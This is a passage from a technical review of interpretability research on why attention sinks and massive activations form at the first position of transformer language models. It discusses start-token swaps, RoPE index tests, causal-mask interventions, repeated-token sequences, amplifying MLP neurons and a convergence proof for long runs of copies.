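Without a start token, every position in a uniform sequence has the hidden state of a first token, a further problem that averaging over repeated tokens does not remove. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B this state has massive activations from about the second block onward, and that its keys are much shorter than those of other tokens and point in a different direction. In the later layers, the probe therefore measures how a first token would attend to copies of itself, which ordinary text does not contain. The short keys also make $\xi$ smaller, which flattens the profile and may help explain the zeros in the RoPE models.

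The LessWrong post *positional kernels of attention heads* avoids this by estimating the profiles of GPT-2 Small from averages over ordinary texts. It approximates each key by separating content from position. The attention pattern calculated from these approximate keys typically differs from the true one by about 5% of the attention.

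## What one distinct token changes

RoPE models lose their attention sink on a uniform sequence, and one different token near the start can restore it. Kiya and colleagues used this contrast as the last step in an argument about why the first position becomes a sink. That position usually differs from the others because it holds the start token, has the first position code, and can attend only to itself under the causal mask. They tested these properties one at a time in five RoPE models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2-7B and pythia-1b), using 100 passages of ordinary text, each 64 tokens long, before turning to repeated tokens. The sink rates below are fractions of a model's heads, at the threshold of 0.3 unless stated otherwise.

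### Moving the start token

Only the Llama and Mistral tokenizers add a start token, so the first test covers three models. Kiya and colleagues swapped the start token with the token at position 16, which put an ordinary word at the front.

| Model | Position 1, normal | Position 1, swapped | Position 16, normal | Position 16, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.9321 | 0.9178 | 0.0001 | 0.7597 |
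| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.9879 | 0.8856 | 0.0000 | 0.4312 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.9833 | 0.1675 | 0.0000 | 0.6376 |

In all three models, a sink formed on the start token at position 16. In the Llama models, the ordinary word at position 1 also remained a sink. Llama-2-7b's sink rates at the two positions add up to about 1.68, so at least two thirds of its heads had a sink at both. In Mistral, most of the sink moved with the start token.

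The two effects begin at different depths. *Attention SinkおよびMassive Activationの発生機序の分解* (木谷, 大橋 and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, followed the swap through the first layers of Llama-3.2-3B. Only the start token was a sink in layer 1, but the ordinary word at position 1 had become one by layer 3. The early effect comes from the start token's embedding. Its layer-1 key is shorter than the key of an average embedding (about 26 against 101), but its cosine with an average query is much higher (0.521 against 0.010). Length times cosine is about 13.6 for the start token and 1.0 for the average embedding, so the start token gets a much higher score.

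Other special tokens can have the same effect. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) replaces one token of a text with an end-of-sequence token. In a model with ordinary attention, that token was the strongest sink in 88 to 95% of evaluations. The model also formed a sink at the first position when the text did not contain the end-of-sequence token.

Removing the start token separates Llama from Mistral even more clearly. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this lowered the sink rate from 0.87 to 0.02 in Mistral-7B-v0.3, but only from 0.96 to 0.90 in Llama-3.2-3B. When they excluded the first two layers, Llama-3.2-3B's rate was 0.967 with or without the start token.

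Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's behaviour to sliding-window attention, under which later tokens cannot attend directly to the start of a long text. They did not test this, and Gu and colleagues report evidence against it. The small models that Gu and colleagues trained with sliding windows still had a sink on the first token of sequences without a start token, provided the window was wide enough. The model they list as Mistral-7B also had a strong sink on random tokens. Those inputs probably had no start token, since the model's sink vanished on repeated tokens. Mistral's dependence on the start token may therefore be specific to version 0.3.

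### A random RoPE index for the first key

Kiya and colleagues left out the start token in all the remaining tests. To examine the position code, they gave the first key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, from 2 to 64. A query at position 40 might then match the first key as if that key were at position 25.

| Model | Normal, threshold 0.3 | Random index, threshold 0.3 | Normal, threshold 0.5 | Random index, threshold 0.5 |
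|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.9305 | 0.9273 | 0.8819 | 0.8663 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.9218 | 0.9133 | 0.8118 | 0.7749 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0343 | 0.1525 | 0.0001 | 0.0960 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.8173 | 0.7931 | 0.6113 | 0.5290 |
| pythia-1b | 0.7337 | 0.7547 | 0.5659 | 0.5749 |

At the usual threshold, no rate fell by more than 0.025, and two rose. At the stricter threshold, Qwen2-7B's rate fell by 0.08, so the index affects how strong its sinks are but does not create them.

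These results are hard to reconcile with the explanation of the sink in *What are you sinking?* (2025). Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri argue there that RoPE favours the first position because only that position has a rotation of zero, and that models learn to exploit this in training. But under RoPE, position affects attention scores only through the distance between tokens, so adding 10 to every position's index would leave the scores unchanged, even though the first position would no longer have a rotation of zero. In the experiment, the first key also still attracted the sink after losing its zero rotation. An intervention on a trained model can't show what happened in training, but sinks also form in models trained without RoPE. Gu and colleagues found them in models with no position encoding, and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports the same for two-layer attention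 networks with only a causal mask, trained on data with no position bias.

Kiya and colleagues changed only the first token's key, and they concede that this cannot exclude every contribution from RoPE. The rotation of the queries, and its interaction with the rotation of the keys, could still matter. However, RoPE cannot cause the first position's massive activations. That position gives itself an attention weight of 1 whatever the score, so its hidden states are the same under any rotation. RoPE can affect only how later queries respond to its key.

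木谷 and colleagues varied both indices, but only for average vectors in layer 1 of Llama-3.2-3B. The start token's key had a high score at every combination they tried. No key index gave consistently high scores for the average embedding.

None of this carries over to GPT-2, where Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink to the first learned position vector.

### Making position 16 attend only to itself

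That leaves the causal mask. Kiya and colleagues made position 16 attend only to itself in every head of every layer, setting its weight on itself to 1 and its weights on all earlier positions to 0. They added no restrictions on later positions. The table gives the sink rate at position 16 and the results of applying the change to only some layers.

| Model | Normal | All layers | Layers 1 to 3 | Layer 1 only |
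|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.0073 | 0.8397 | 0.7724 | 0.0241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0012 | 0.7424 | 0.6670 | 0.1310 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0373 | 0.1509 | 0.1396 | 0.1385 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0000 | 0.5085 | 0.4737 | 0.0036 |
| pythia-1b | 0.0000 | 0.4703 | 0.4296 | 0.4443 |

The forced weight of 1 from position 16 to itself adds only about 0.02 to these rates, because the measure averages over the 49 positions from 16 to 64. The rest must come from later positions, which began to attend to an ordinary word in the middle of a passage as a sink. Massive activations also appeared at that word.

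The size of the effect depends on the text. Llama-2-7b's rate at position 16 was 0.84 on WikiText, 0.64 on SlimPajama and 0.56 on GSM8K math problems. Position matters less. On WikiText, the rate was 0.85 at position 8 and 0.82 at position 32.

The massive activations in the all-layer version are not very surprising. A token that attends only to itself in every layer goes through the same computation as it would at the front of a sequence. RoPE does not change its value vectors, so it ends up with exactly the same hidden states. The experiment shows that later queries respond to those states even when the token is at position 16.

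Restricting the change to the first three layers is a harder test, because position 16 can then gather information from earlier tokens in every later layer. The restricted change still produced 90 to 93% of the full effect in all five models. Applying it to three middle or three late layers instead left the rate at its normal level.

Layer 1 alone was nearly enough in Mistral and pythia-1b but had almost no effect in Llama-2-7b and Qwen2-7B. 木谷 and colleagues found a similar difference between models when they masked the first token, so that the second could attend only to itself. The sink then moved to the second token. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking in layer 1 alone was enough to move the sink, but masking in layer 2 alone was not. In Llama-2-7b, masking in layer 2 alone was enough.

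Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) obtained the main result independently in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. They blocked the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and it became a sink in both models.

### One odd token among copies

Forcing a position to attend only to itself concentrates the attention weights on that position and makes the output a single value vector instead of an average of several. Kiya and colleagues suspected that the second change is the one that matters.

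Repeated tokens separate two possible causes of massive activations, concentrated attention and an unmixed value. In the sequence A A, the second position divides its attention between both copies but still has an unmixed value. It should therefore have massive activations if an unmixed value causes them, but not if concentrated attention does.

Kiya and colleagues compared four kinds of sequence, each with 64 tokens and no start token. For every model, they generated 100 sequences of each kind, choosing the repeated token and the distinct token at random. In the short forms below, the last A stands for all the remaining copies of the repeated token.

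- A A A A: every position has only copies of itself behind it, so every position is unmixed.
- B A A A: position 1 is unmixed. Position 2 averages the values of B and A, and so does every later position.
- A B A A: position 1 is unmixed. The odd token at position 2 is already mixed, because it attends to the A before it.
- A A B A: positions 1 and 2 are unmixed, and everything from the odd token onward is mixed.

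The copies before the odd token have identical hidden states after every layer, by the same proof as for a uniform sequence, so their values remain equal. Softmax gives every available position a nonzero weight, so every position from the odd token onward averages at least two different values.

The sink rates at position 1 were as follows.

| Model | A A A A | B A A A | A B A A | A A B A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
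| Llama-2-7b | 0.0000 | 0.7754 | 0.7955 | 0.6829 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0000 | 0.7740 | 0.8042 | 0.6876 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0000 | 0.1548 | 0.1568 | 0.0737 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0000 | 0.5482 | 0.5404 | 0.4179 |
| pythia-1b | 0.0000 | 0.0055 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The uniform sequence has a sink rate of zero because no position stands out. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position has massive activations. A single distinct token restores the sink by removing these activations from later positions. In the other three sequences, they appeared at position 1, and also at position 2 in A A B A, then subsided.

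A B A A is the most informative of the four. The sink is at position 1, on an A, and not on the odd token B, so a token does not have to be unusual, like the start token, to attract attention. That A is the same token as the 62 copies after B and differs from them only in what comes before it. In A A B A, position 2 also has massive activations, so being first is not essential either.

Position 2 of A A B A has the same hidden states as position 1, so it must have massive activations whenever position 1 does. Because position 2 divides its attention, a position doesn't have to attend only to itself to have massive activations. The loss of massive activations after the odd token, however, could have turned out differently. In a first-layer head with equal scores, the last copy of A in B A A A would give B only 1/64 of its attention. Even so, in the Llama models and Qwen2-7B, later copies differed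 enough from the first position for a sink to form at that position.

Li and colleagues tested a related idea on ordinary inputs. Averaging tends to pull an attention output toward the mean of the value vectors, whereas an unmixed value keeps its distance from that mean. They took the output $o$ at token index 10 and moved it away from the mean value vector $\mu$:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda (o - \mu)$$

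With a large enough $\lambda$, the token became a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not make it one, so a longer vector is not enough. The effect depends on how far the output lies from the average, a difference that neurons in the early MLPs then amplify. The token still attended to its context as usual, which is further evidence that a sink does not require concentrated attention.

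### Why the sink seems to collapse in A A B A

When two copies of a token come before the distinct one, they share the sink, so the sink rate at position 1 is low. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama-2-7b's rate there is 0.6146 for B A A A and 0.6529 for A B A A, but only 0.0843 for A A B A. Llama-3.2-3B's rate for A A B A is 0.0182.

Suppose a head divides all its attention equally between the two copies. Position 1 gives itself a weight of 1, because it has no alternative, and each of the other 63 positions gives it 0.5. Its average is

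$$\frac{1 + 63 \times 0.5}{64} \approx 0.508$$

This is barely above the threshold and leaves no attention for other positions. If positions 3 to 64 each give a total share $s$ to the two copies, position 1 gets an average of $(1.5 + 31s)/64$, which exceeds 0.5 only when $s$ is above 0.98. A head that put 95% of its attention on the two copies would not count as having a sink, even though the first position of B A A A would pass the threshold with a share of just 0.49.

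A shared sink also needs more attention to pass the usual threshold of 0.3. A single sink needs a share of about 0.29 from later positions, while the pair needs 0.57 between them. This is one likely reason the A A B A rates are lower at that threshold too, so a lower rate is not evidence of a weaker sink. The few heads that still pass at 0.5 may attend more to one of the copies, which is possible with RoPE because the copies are at different distances from the query.

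With more copies in front of the odd token, the measure soon fails altogether. If a head divided all its attention equally among those copies, position 1 would receive an average of about 0.35 of the attention with three copies and 0.27 with four. The four-copy average is below the usual threshold, so the rate would be zero despite the four equal sinks. The uniform sequence is the extreme case, with 64 copies and an average of about 0.07.

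Position 16 in the earlier intervention shows the same sharing. Llama-2-7b's rate at that position was 0.84 at a threshold of 0.3 but 0.0095 at 0.5. At the 0.5 threshold, the intervention also lowered the rate at position 1 in the same passages from 0.88 to 0.54. Position 1 kept a higher rate than position 16 because positions 2 to 15 come before the new sink, so the old one is the only sink they can attend to.

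Peng and colleagues' results suggest that splitting a sink makes a model's predictions worse. They repeated the first token of ordinary passages up to eight times and measured the model's prediction loss on the text that followed. Repeating the start token raised Llama-3.2-1B's loss from 3.22 to 3.92, and repeating an ordinary first word raised it from 3.32 to 3.66. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, repeating the start token raised the loss from 2.44 to 2.91, but repeating an ordinary first word raised it only from 2.39 to 2.44. Mistral has almost no sink on an ordinary first word, so there was little to split. Repetition also makes the input less natural, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of splitting the sink.

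### The weak responses and other exceptions

Two of the five models fit the hypothesis poorly in the repeated-token test, apparently for different reasons. Without its start token, Mistral-7B-v0.3 has almost no first-position sink, even on ordinary text, where the rate is 0.0343. Its first position has an unmixed value in every head, as in any causal model, so an unmixed value is not sufficient for a sink. Because the sink at position 1 was so weak, there was also little reason to expect a strong one at position 16.

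Mistral's sink may form elsewhere when the start token is missing. Before the intervention, Mistral's rates at positions 15, 16 and 17 were 0.0187, 0.0373 and 0.0187, higher than in any of the other models. A sink that formed on a different word or punctuation mark in each passage would produce small rates like these at many positions. Kiya and colleagues did not investigate this.

The problem with pythia-1b is confined to repeated tokens. On ordinary text, it had a sink rate of 0.73 at position 1, and forcing self-attention at position 16 produced a rate of 0.47. With repeated tokens, its best rate at length 64 was 0.0055. The attention maps of short repeated-token examples still matched the predicted direction. In a seven-token sequence of "home" with one "cat", the "cat" token and the one after it received less attention than the other copies of "home".

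Pythia-1b also responded much more strongly to shorter sequences. At length 16, its rate was 0.62 for B A A A and 0.0067 for a uniform sequence. By length 32, the B A A A rate had fallen to 0.087. Fixed thresholds are easier to pass in short sequences, but the uniform sequence of the same length controls for that. The response may weaken with length because later copies of A contain so little of B that they resemble the unmixed first position and compete with it. Kiya and colleagues suggest that the similarity between the two tokens' value vectors may also matter, but they did not measure it. If A and B have nearly equal value vectors, averaging them changes very little.

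Their definition doesn't allow for such cases because it classes every value as either unmixed or mixed. They propose a continuous "Value Mixing Index" as future work. A graded measure would be useful for models trained with a prefix mask, which lets the first few tokens attend to one another in both directions. When these tokens differ, all of them have mixed values. Yet *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* reports sinks on all the prefix tokens, and Gu and colleagues also found the sink among the prefix tokens in their small models. The prefix tokens do average fewer values than most later positions, and a graded version of the hypothesis could take this into account.

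Training can also move the sink from the first position, which can attend only to itself, to a later one that mixes in other tokens. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the resulting model had a sink rate of 0.14 at position 2 and 0.02 at position 1. When they randomised only the second token, the sink stayed at position 1, with a rate of 0.21. A model can reliably recognise the first position by its unmixed value, but whether the sink forms there depends on the training data.

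Ordinary text poses a similar difficulty, because sinks sometimes form on full stops and line breaks in the middle of a passage. Those tokens follow varied context, and no mask isolates them from it. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether unmixed values can explain these sinks.

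## How early layers turn an unmixed value into a sink

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first attention layer's output is only moderately longer at the first position, where the value is unmixed, than at the 65th (an average length of 0.87 versus 0.59). Yet after two layers the first position has massive activations, and most heads in the remaining layers attend to it. Several groups have traced the steps in between, mainly in Llama models. They agree that attention leaves a small difference at the first position, an early MLP then amplifies it, and later layers turn the result into a key that many queries match. They disagree about whether the MLP responds to the vector's norm, its direction or its variance.

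### The mark left by the first attention layer

In Llama-2-7b, Yona and colleagues found that a token's own query and key are nearly orthogonal in the first layer's heads, so the token's attention score for itself is close to zero. They call these heads "other token detectors" because they attend mostly to other tokens when there are any. At the first position, the causal mask leaves only the token itself, so the head outputs that token's value. After this layer, the hidden states of first tokens and later tokens are linearly separable, and a single neuron in the first layer's MLP, number 912, separates them perfectly.

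This behaviour may explain why one odd token has such a large effect in a repeated-token sequence. In a sequence of one B followed by 63 A's, the last A gives B only 1/64 of its attention if all scores are equal. If B's score is 4.14 higher than each A's, B gets half, because $e^{4.14} \approx 63$. A head that attends less to copies of the current token could therefore remove the mark from every later A. The explanation may hold only for Llama-2, since Yona and colleagues did not find this first-layer behaviour in the other models they studied.

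In Llama-2-7b, Kiya and colleagues created a strong sink at position 16 by forcing that position to attend only to itself in the first three layers, but doing so in the first layer alone was not enough. The second attention layer also runs before the MLP that produces the massive activations, so ordinary mixing there can presumably undo the first layer's effect.

Two different tokens can both carry the mark. Yona and colleagues found that for many tokens, the output of one head is enough to put the state on the first-token side of the boundary, and they grouped tokens by that head. In the pair "Sch Com", both tokens belong to head 4's group, and their norms after the second layer's MLP were 18.4 and 16.5, far above those of ordinary later tokens. "Com" attends to a different token, so its value is mixed by Kiya and colleagues' definition, but the mixing may be slight if tokens in the same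 group have similar values in that head.

Sun and colleagues propose a similar explanation for sinks on full stops and line breaks, which Kiya and colleagues did not explain. The embeddings of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the learned scaling vector of RMSNorm, so they are unusually long after normalisation. In many heads in the early layers, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself, whatever comes before it. Its high attention score with itself means it takes in little from earlier tokens, much like the first token, which the mask prevents from attending to any other.

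### The neurons that add the large entries

In a Llama-style MLP, each neuron $j$ multiplies two projections of the input $x$ and uses the product to scale an output vector $w_j$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)\,w_j$$

SiLU is a smooth gate that returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, and roughly zero when it is large and negative. If $x$ aligns with both $g_j$ and $u_j$, the neuron's output grows with the square of the alignment.

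To find the neurons behind the large norms, Yona and colleagues ranked them by the size of their contribution at the start token and set the top candidates to zero. The test input repeated each of six tokens, including "the", "one" and "dust", 1,200 times. In Llama-2-7b, zeroing two neurons in the second layer's MLP, 7890 and 10411, sharply reduced the norm at both the start token and the repeated tokens. The same neurons therefore produce the large norms in both places. This is expected from the identical-states proof, since the states in a long run approach those of a lone first token.

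Two other groups found these neurons by different methods. Li and colleagues looked for neurons with exceptionally long weight vectors and found neuron 7890 among them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, used sequences of five random tokens without a start token. They used the weights to predict which neurons would dominate the MLP's output at the first position, and found neurons 10411 and 7890. The agreement suggests that the same neurons amplify both the start token and an ordinary first word, even though the model processes the two differently before that point.

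| Model | MLP layer, counting from zero | Main neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 2 | 7003 | Yona and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 7890, 10411 | Yona and colleagues; Mao and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 198, 2427 | Yona and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1 | 2427, 198 | Mao and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 1417 | Mao and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1 | 7310, 8572 | Yona and colleagues |
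| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | 0, 2 | Mao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 5601, 3295, 3750 | Mao and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 11696, 1368 | Mao and colleagues |

Yona and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention than ablation. They left neuron 7890 unchanged at the first position and set its value at every later position to its value at the second. This kept the normal sink but stopped repeated tokens from activating the neuron. Llama-2-7b's scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than one point, so on ordinary text this neuron seems to matter little after the first position.

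### A squared response

Sun and colleagues describe the MLP as a "directional quadratic amplifier". Each channel that develops a massive activation has nearly the same trigger direction $s_\star$, and its output is approximately

$$\lambda_\star (s_\star \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_\star\, d \cos^2\theta$$

Here $d$ is the width of the hidden state, $\theta$ is the angle between the normalised input and the trigger direction, and $\lambda_\star$ is a very large number that depends on the channel. Doubling $\cos\theta$ quadruples the output. The affected channels always spike together and in nearly fixed proportions because they share the same trigger.

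At the first position, attention reduces to multiplication by one matrix, which is the same for every input. Sun and colleagues argue that this matrix turns almost any token towards the trigger. When they put each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens at the first position, 31,887 developed massive activations. The share was above 98% in all seven models they tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

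The formula assumes that SiLU returns its input almost unchanged, and Mao and colleagues found this to be roughly true in only one of their six models, Llama-2-7B. The gate's input and output had a cosine similarity of 0.97 in that model, compared with 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Without the assumption, they derive that if one channel of the input has a large value $x$, the gate lets some neurons through and blocks the others, and the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector.

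In Llama-3.2-1B that channel is number 894. In one random sequence its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four, a contrast of about 78 to 1 after squaring. Mao and colleagues conclude that this single channel controls massive activations, but their intervention supports a weaker claim. They overwrote the channel at the first token of ten sentences and measured the average attention to that token in the next layer. Attention was 0.89 with the natural value and with every replacement down to −2.5, and it dropped to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. The first token therefore kept its sink even when its value in channel 894 was typical of an ordinary token. An extreme negative value can switch the sink off, but the first token's other channels must carry enough of the signal to maintain the sink when this channel's value isn't high.

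### From a large entry to a key

The MLP writes its output to very few channels. In Llama-2-7b, Li and colleagues found that most of neuron 7890's output weights are near zero, while a few, such as the one for channel 2533, are large. The next layer normalises the hidden state before computing keys, and one huge entry makes the others tiny. After normalisation, channel 2533 had a magnitude of 1.26 at the first token, compared with an average of 0.0048 across channels.

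The key is then roughly one row of the head's key matrix times a constant. It is almost the same for every text, so the model can learn queries that match it. Li and colleagues found that in the heads whose query matrix is best aligned with this key, nearly every token's query has a positive score with it. Other heads, whose queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, do not form a sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that after one early layer, the first token's state points in almost the same direction for every input, and that sinks appear in the layers that follow.

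Peng and colleagues explain why a very long vector is useful here. If a small change $\delta$ is added to a hidden state $x$, only the part of it perpendicular to $x$ affects the direction, and normalisation divides that part by the root-mean-square size $r(x)$ of the state's entries:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{Norm}(x) \approx \frac{\delta_\perp}{r(x)}$$

A state with entries 100 times larger therefore turns a hundredth as much. Peng and colleagues apply this to training updates, but the algebra also holds for what later layers add to the residual stream.

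A model can evidently learn to make such a key, and so turn the first position's peculiarity into a sink, without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation. In the standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink rate was 46.0%. Adding a normalisation at the end of each block cut the largest activation to 520 but left the sink rate at 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with an element-wise function cut the largest activation to 153, and the sink rate was 61.0%.

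### What averaging does to a value

Peng and colleagues call the first two layers the "P0-Sink Circuit", where P0 stands for position zero. In Llama-3.1-8B without a start token, the first position's hidden states point in nearly the same direction for all inputs after these two layers. To show how attention could start the process, they use a simplified model in which the value vectors lie on a cone. Each value has length 1 and the same cosine $\alpha$ with a shared axis $u$:

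$$v_i = \alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, s_i$$

The vector $s_i$ has length 1, is perpendicular to $u$, and points in an independent random direction for each token. If a head outputs $c = \sum_i p_i v_i$ with attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first term comes from the part of the values that all tokens share, which averaging preserves because the weights sum to one. The second comes from the token-specific parts, which partly cancel as attention spreads over more tokens.

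Take $\alpha^2 = 0.3$. One token gives 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. For sixteen distinct tokens with equal weights, $\sum p_i^2$ is 1/16 and the squared length falls to about 0.34. Sixteen identical tokens give 1 again, because their average is the value they share. (The formula itself would wrongly give 0.34 for them, since it assumes that the token-specific parts are independent.)

Peng and colleagues measured the length of the first attention layer's output in three models, without a start token.

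| Model | Index 0 | Index 1 | Index 4 | Index 16 | Index 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

The lengths fall with position, as the model predicts, but more slowly than they would with equal weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the squared length at index 64 is 46% of its value at index 0, compared with 31% for equal weights and $\alpha^2 = 0.3$. At that $\alpha$, 46% corresponds to an even average over only four or five tokens, which is plausible if the heads concentrate their attention. But 0.3 is only an illustration, and a larger $\alpha$ would fit the 46% equally well.

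### Norm, direction or variance

Peng and colleagues say that the MLPs detect the greater length of the first position's output. This is hard to accept for Llama-3.2-1B, where they measured the second token's output as only 1% shorter than the first's on average. In the same model, Mao and colleagues found a value of 8.8 in the decisive channel at the first token and 0.8 at the second. A 1% difference in average length cannot account for that gap. Normalisation also removes the overall length before the input reaches the MLP.

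The scaling experiment by Li and colleagues is further evidence against length, since amplifying an output's distance from the mean value $\mu$ created a sink but multiplying the whole output $o$ by the same factor $\lambda$ did not. The two interventions are closely related:

$$\lambda o = \big[\mu + \lambda(o-\mu)\big] + (\lambda-1)\mu$$

The expression in brackets is the intervention that worked. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ also adds $(\lambda-1)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the part that all values share, and this extra term was enough to prevent the sink.

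The cone model shows why. The token-specific part makes up 70% of the squared length of an unmixed value, but only 13% in an average of sixteen distinct tokens. Multiplying the average's distance from the mean by 4 restores the share to 70% and the total length to 1. Multiplying the whole output by 4 makes it more than twice as long as an unmixed value but leaves the token-specific share at 13%. Li and colleagues used much more amplification than is needed to restore the natural proportions. Their comparison for Llama-3-8B uses $\lambda = 30$ on the eleventh token, where the cone model with equal weights would call for about 3.3. Their result therefore establishes which part of the output can cause a sink, but not that this part is large enough to do so at its natural size.

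Direction is a better candidate than length, but Peng and colleagues' argument for it conflicts with their own cone model. They write that mixing makes the shared direction less consistent, while the unmixed output keeps a stable direction across inputs. In the cone model, mixing makes the direction more consistent, because averaging removes the parts that differ. Two unmixed values from different texts have a cosine of 0.3, while two averages of sixteen tokens have a cosine of about 0.87.

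Li and colleagues' measurements agree with the cone model. They fed Llama-2-7b sequences of random tokens and computed how much each dimension of the second layer's attention output varied across sequences. The variation was greatest at the first position and fell steeply at later positions. The first position's states become nearly constant only after the second layer's MLP processes them.

An MLP may recognise unmixed values, even though they point in many different directions, by detecting their weak alignment with the shared axis. When outputs in the cone model are rescaled to length 1, an unmixed value has a cosine of 0.55 with that axis, while an average of sixteen has 0.93. A single threshold separates the two, as neuron 912 does in Llama-2-7b. The real computation is more complicated because the residual stream adds the token's embedding before normalisation.

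Variance therefore describes what averaging removes well, but it is a property of many inputs, and an MLP receives one vector at a time. After normalisation, the MLP can respond only to that vector's direction. The length of the token-specific part still matters because adding a longer vector changes the direction of the residual stream more.

Results from an architecture that Li and colleagues tested fit this reading. They rescaled every head's output to a standard length during training, in models with 152 million parameters. Attention to the first token fell, and the ratio of that token's largest entry to its average entry, averaged over layers, dropped from 83 to 34. In the cone model, the token-specific part of the output is 4 times as long at the first position as in an average of sixteen values. Rescaling reduces that factor to about 2.3, so one would expect a weaker effect.

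The experiment can't rule out that longer training would strengthen the sink again. Peng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model without a start token. Its sink rate was 10% after 20 billion tokens of text, the amount Li and colleagues used, and 80% after 100 billion.

### Why Mistral needs its start token

Mistral-7B-v0.3's first-position sink nearly disappears without the start token. This is unexpected if the mask gives every causal model an unmixed value at the first position, because the sink should then form with any token. The sink does not form later in the network either, since the sink rate stayed below 2% when Peng and colleagues excluded the first one, two or three layers.

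Peng and colleagues propose that a model with a sliding window gains little from learning a sink at a position that later tokens cannot reach, so it relies on the start token's embedding instead. One reason to doubt this is that Gu and colleagues' small models formed a first-token sink despite a sliding window.

Results from two other Mistral models add to the doubt. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Yona and colleagues found that long runs of an ordinary token acquire the same high norm as the start token, and that ablating neurons 7310 and 8572 lowers both norms. This model can evidently trigger its amplifier without a start token. In Ministral-3-3B, a later model, Mao and colleagues found massive activations at the first of five random tokens, again without a start token.

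Mistral-7B-v0.3 also has the unmixed value, but its early MLPs seldom amplify it. Kiya and colleagues report that the model's response to repeated tokens depends on which tokens are repeated. In the models that Sun and colleagues tested, an unmixed value brings nearly every token's embedding close enough to the model's trigger direction. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, it may do so for only some tokens. Running Sun and colleagues' vocabulary-wide test on this model would show whether this explanation is right.

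## How many repetitions it takes after a prefix

Most prompts begin with a start token or other text, so a run of identical words inside them is not a uniform sequence. The first "home" after a prefix mixes the prefix's values with its own, so the identical-states proof does not apply. But each further copy reduces the prefix's share of the mix. After several hundred or several thousand copies, the repeated word has the massive activations of a first token in some Llama and Mistral models.

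### The limit of a long run

Yona and colleagues consider a prefix of $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of another token. They prove that as $n$ grows, the hidden state of the last copy converges to the state that token would have if it were the entire input. The theorem requires a bounded position encoding that acts only on queries and keys. RoPE meets this condition, but GPT-2's learned position vectors do not.

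The proof starts with a single layer. Suppose the largest and smallest scaled scores in a head differ by at most $\delta$. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, show that no token can then have an attention weight above $e^{\delta}/n$ among $n$ tokens, because even the highest-scoring token competes with $n-1$ others that are at most $\delta$ below it. All the copies have the same value vector $v$, so the head's output differs from $v$ only through the prefix:

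$$z - v = \sum_{j \le k} \alpha_j (v_j - v), \qquad \|z - v\| \le \frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Here $r$ is the length of the longest value vector. Since $r$, $k$ and $\delta$ do not depend on $n$, the difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. The MLP is continuous, so its outputs converge too.

The bound is too loose to predict how many copies a real model needs. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ in Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 over the heads of the 2B model and 5.82 over those of the 7B model. At the 2B average, $e^{\delta}$ is about 296, so the bound on a single attention weight is above 1, and rules nothing out, until there are about 300 tokens. The largest $\delta$ in Gemma 7B was 32.74, which makes the bound useless at any practical length.

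In the second layer, the last copy attends to early copies whose states are still far from the limit. Yona and colleagues' induction step uses only the convergence of the last position, so it does not account for these copies. The gap is not hard to close, because under the causal mask a copy's state does not depend on what follows it. For any tolerance, then, only a fixed number $m$ of early copies have states outside it, however long the run becomes. If those copies count as part of the prefix, the total weight of this longer prefix is at most $(k+m)e^{\delta}/n$, which still goes to zero. The same argument works at every later layer.

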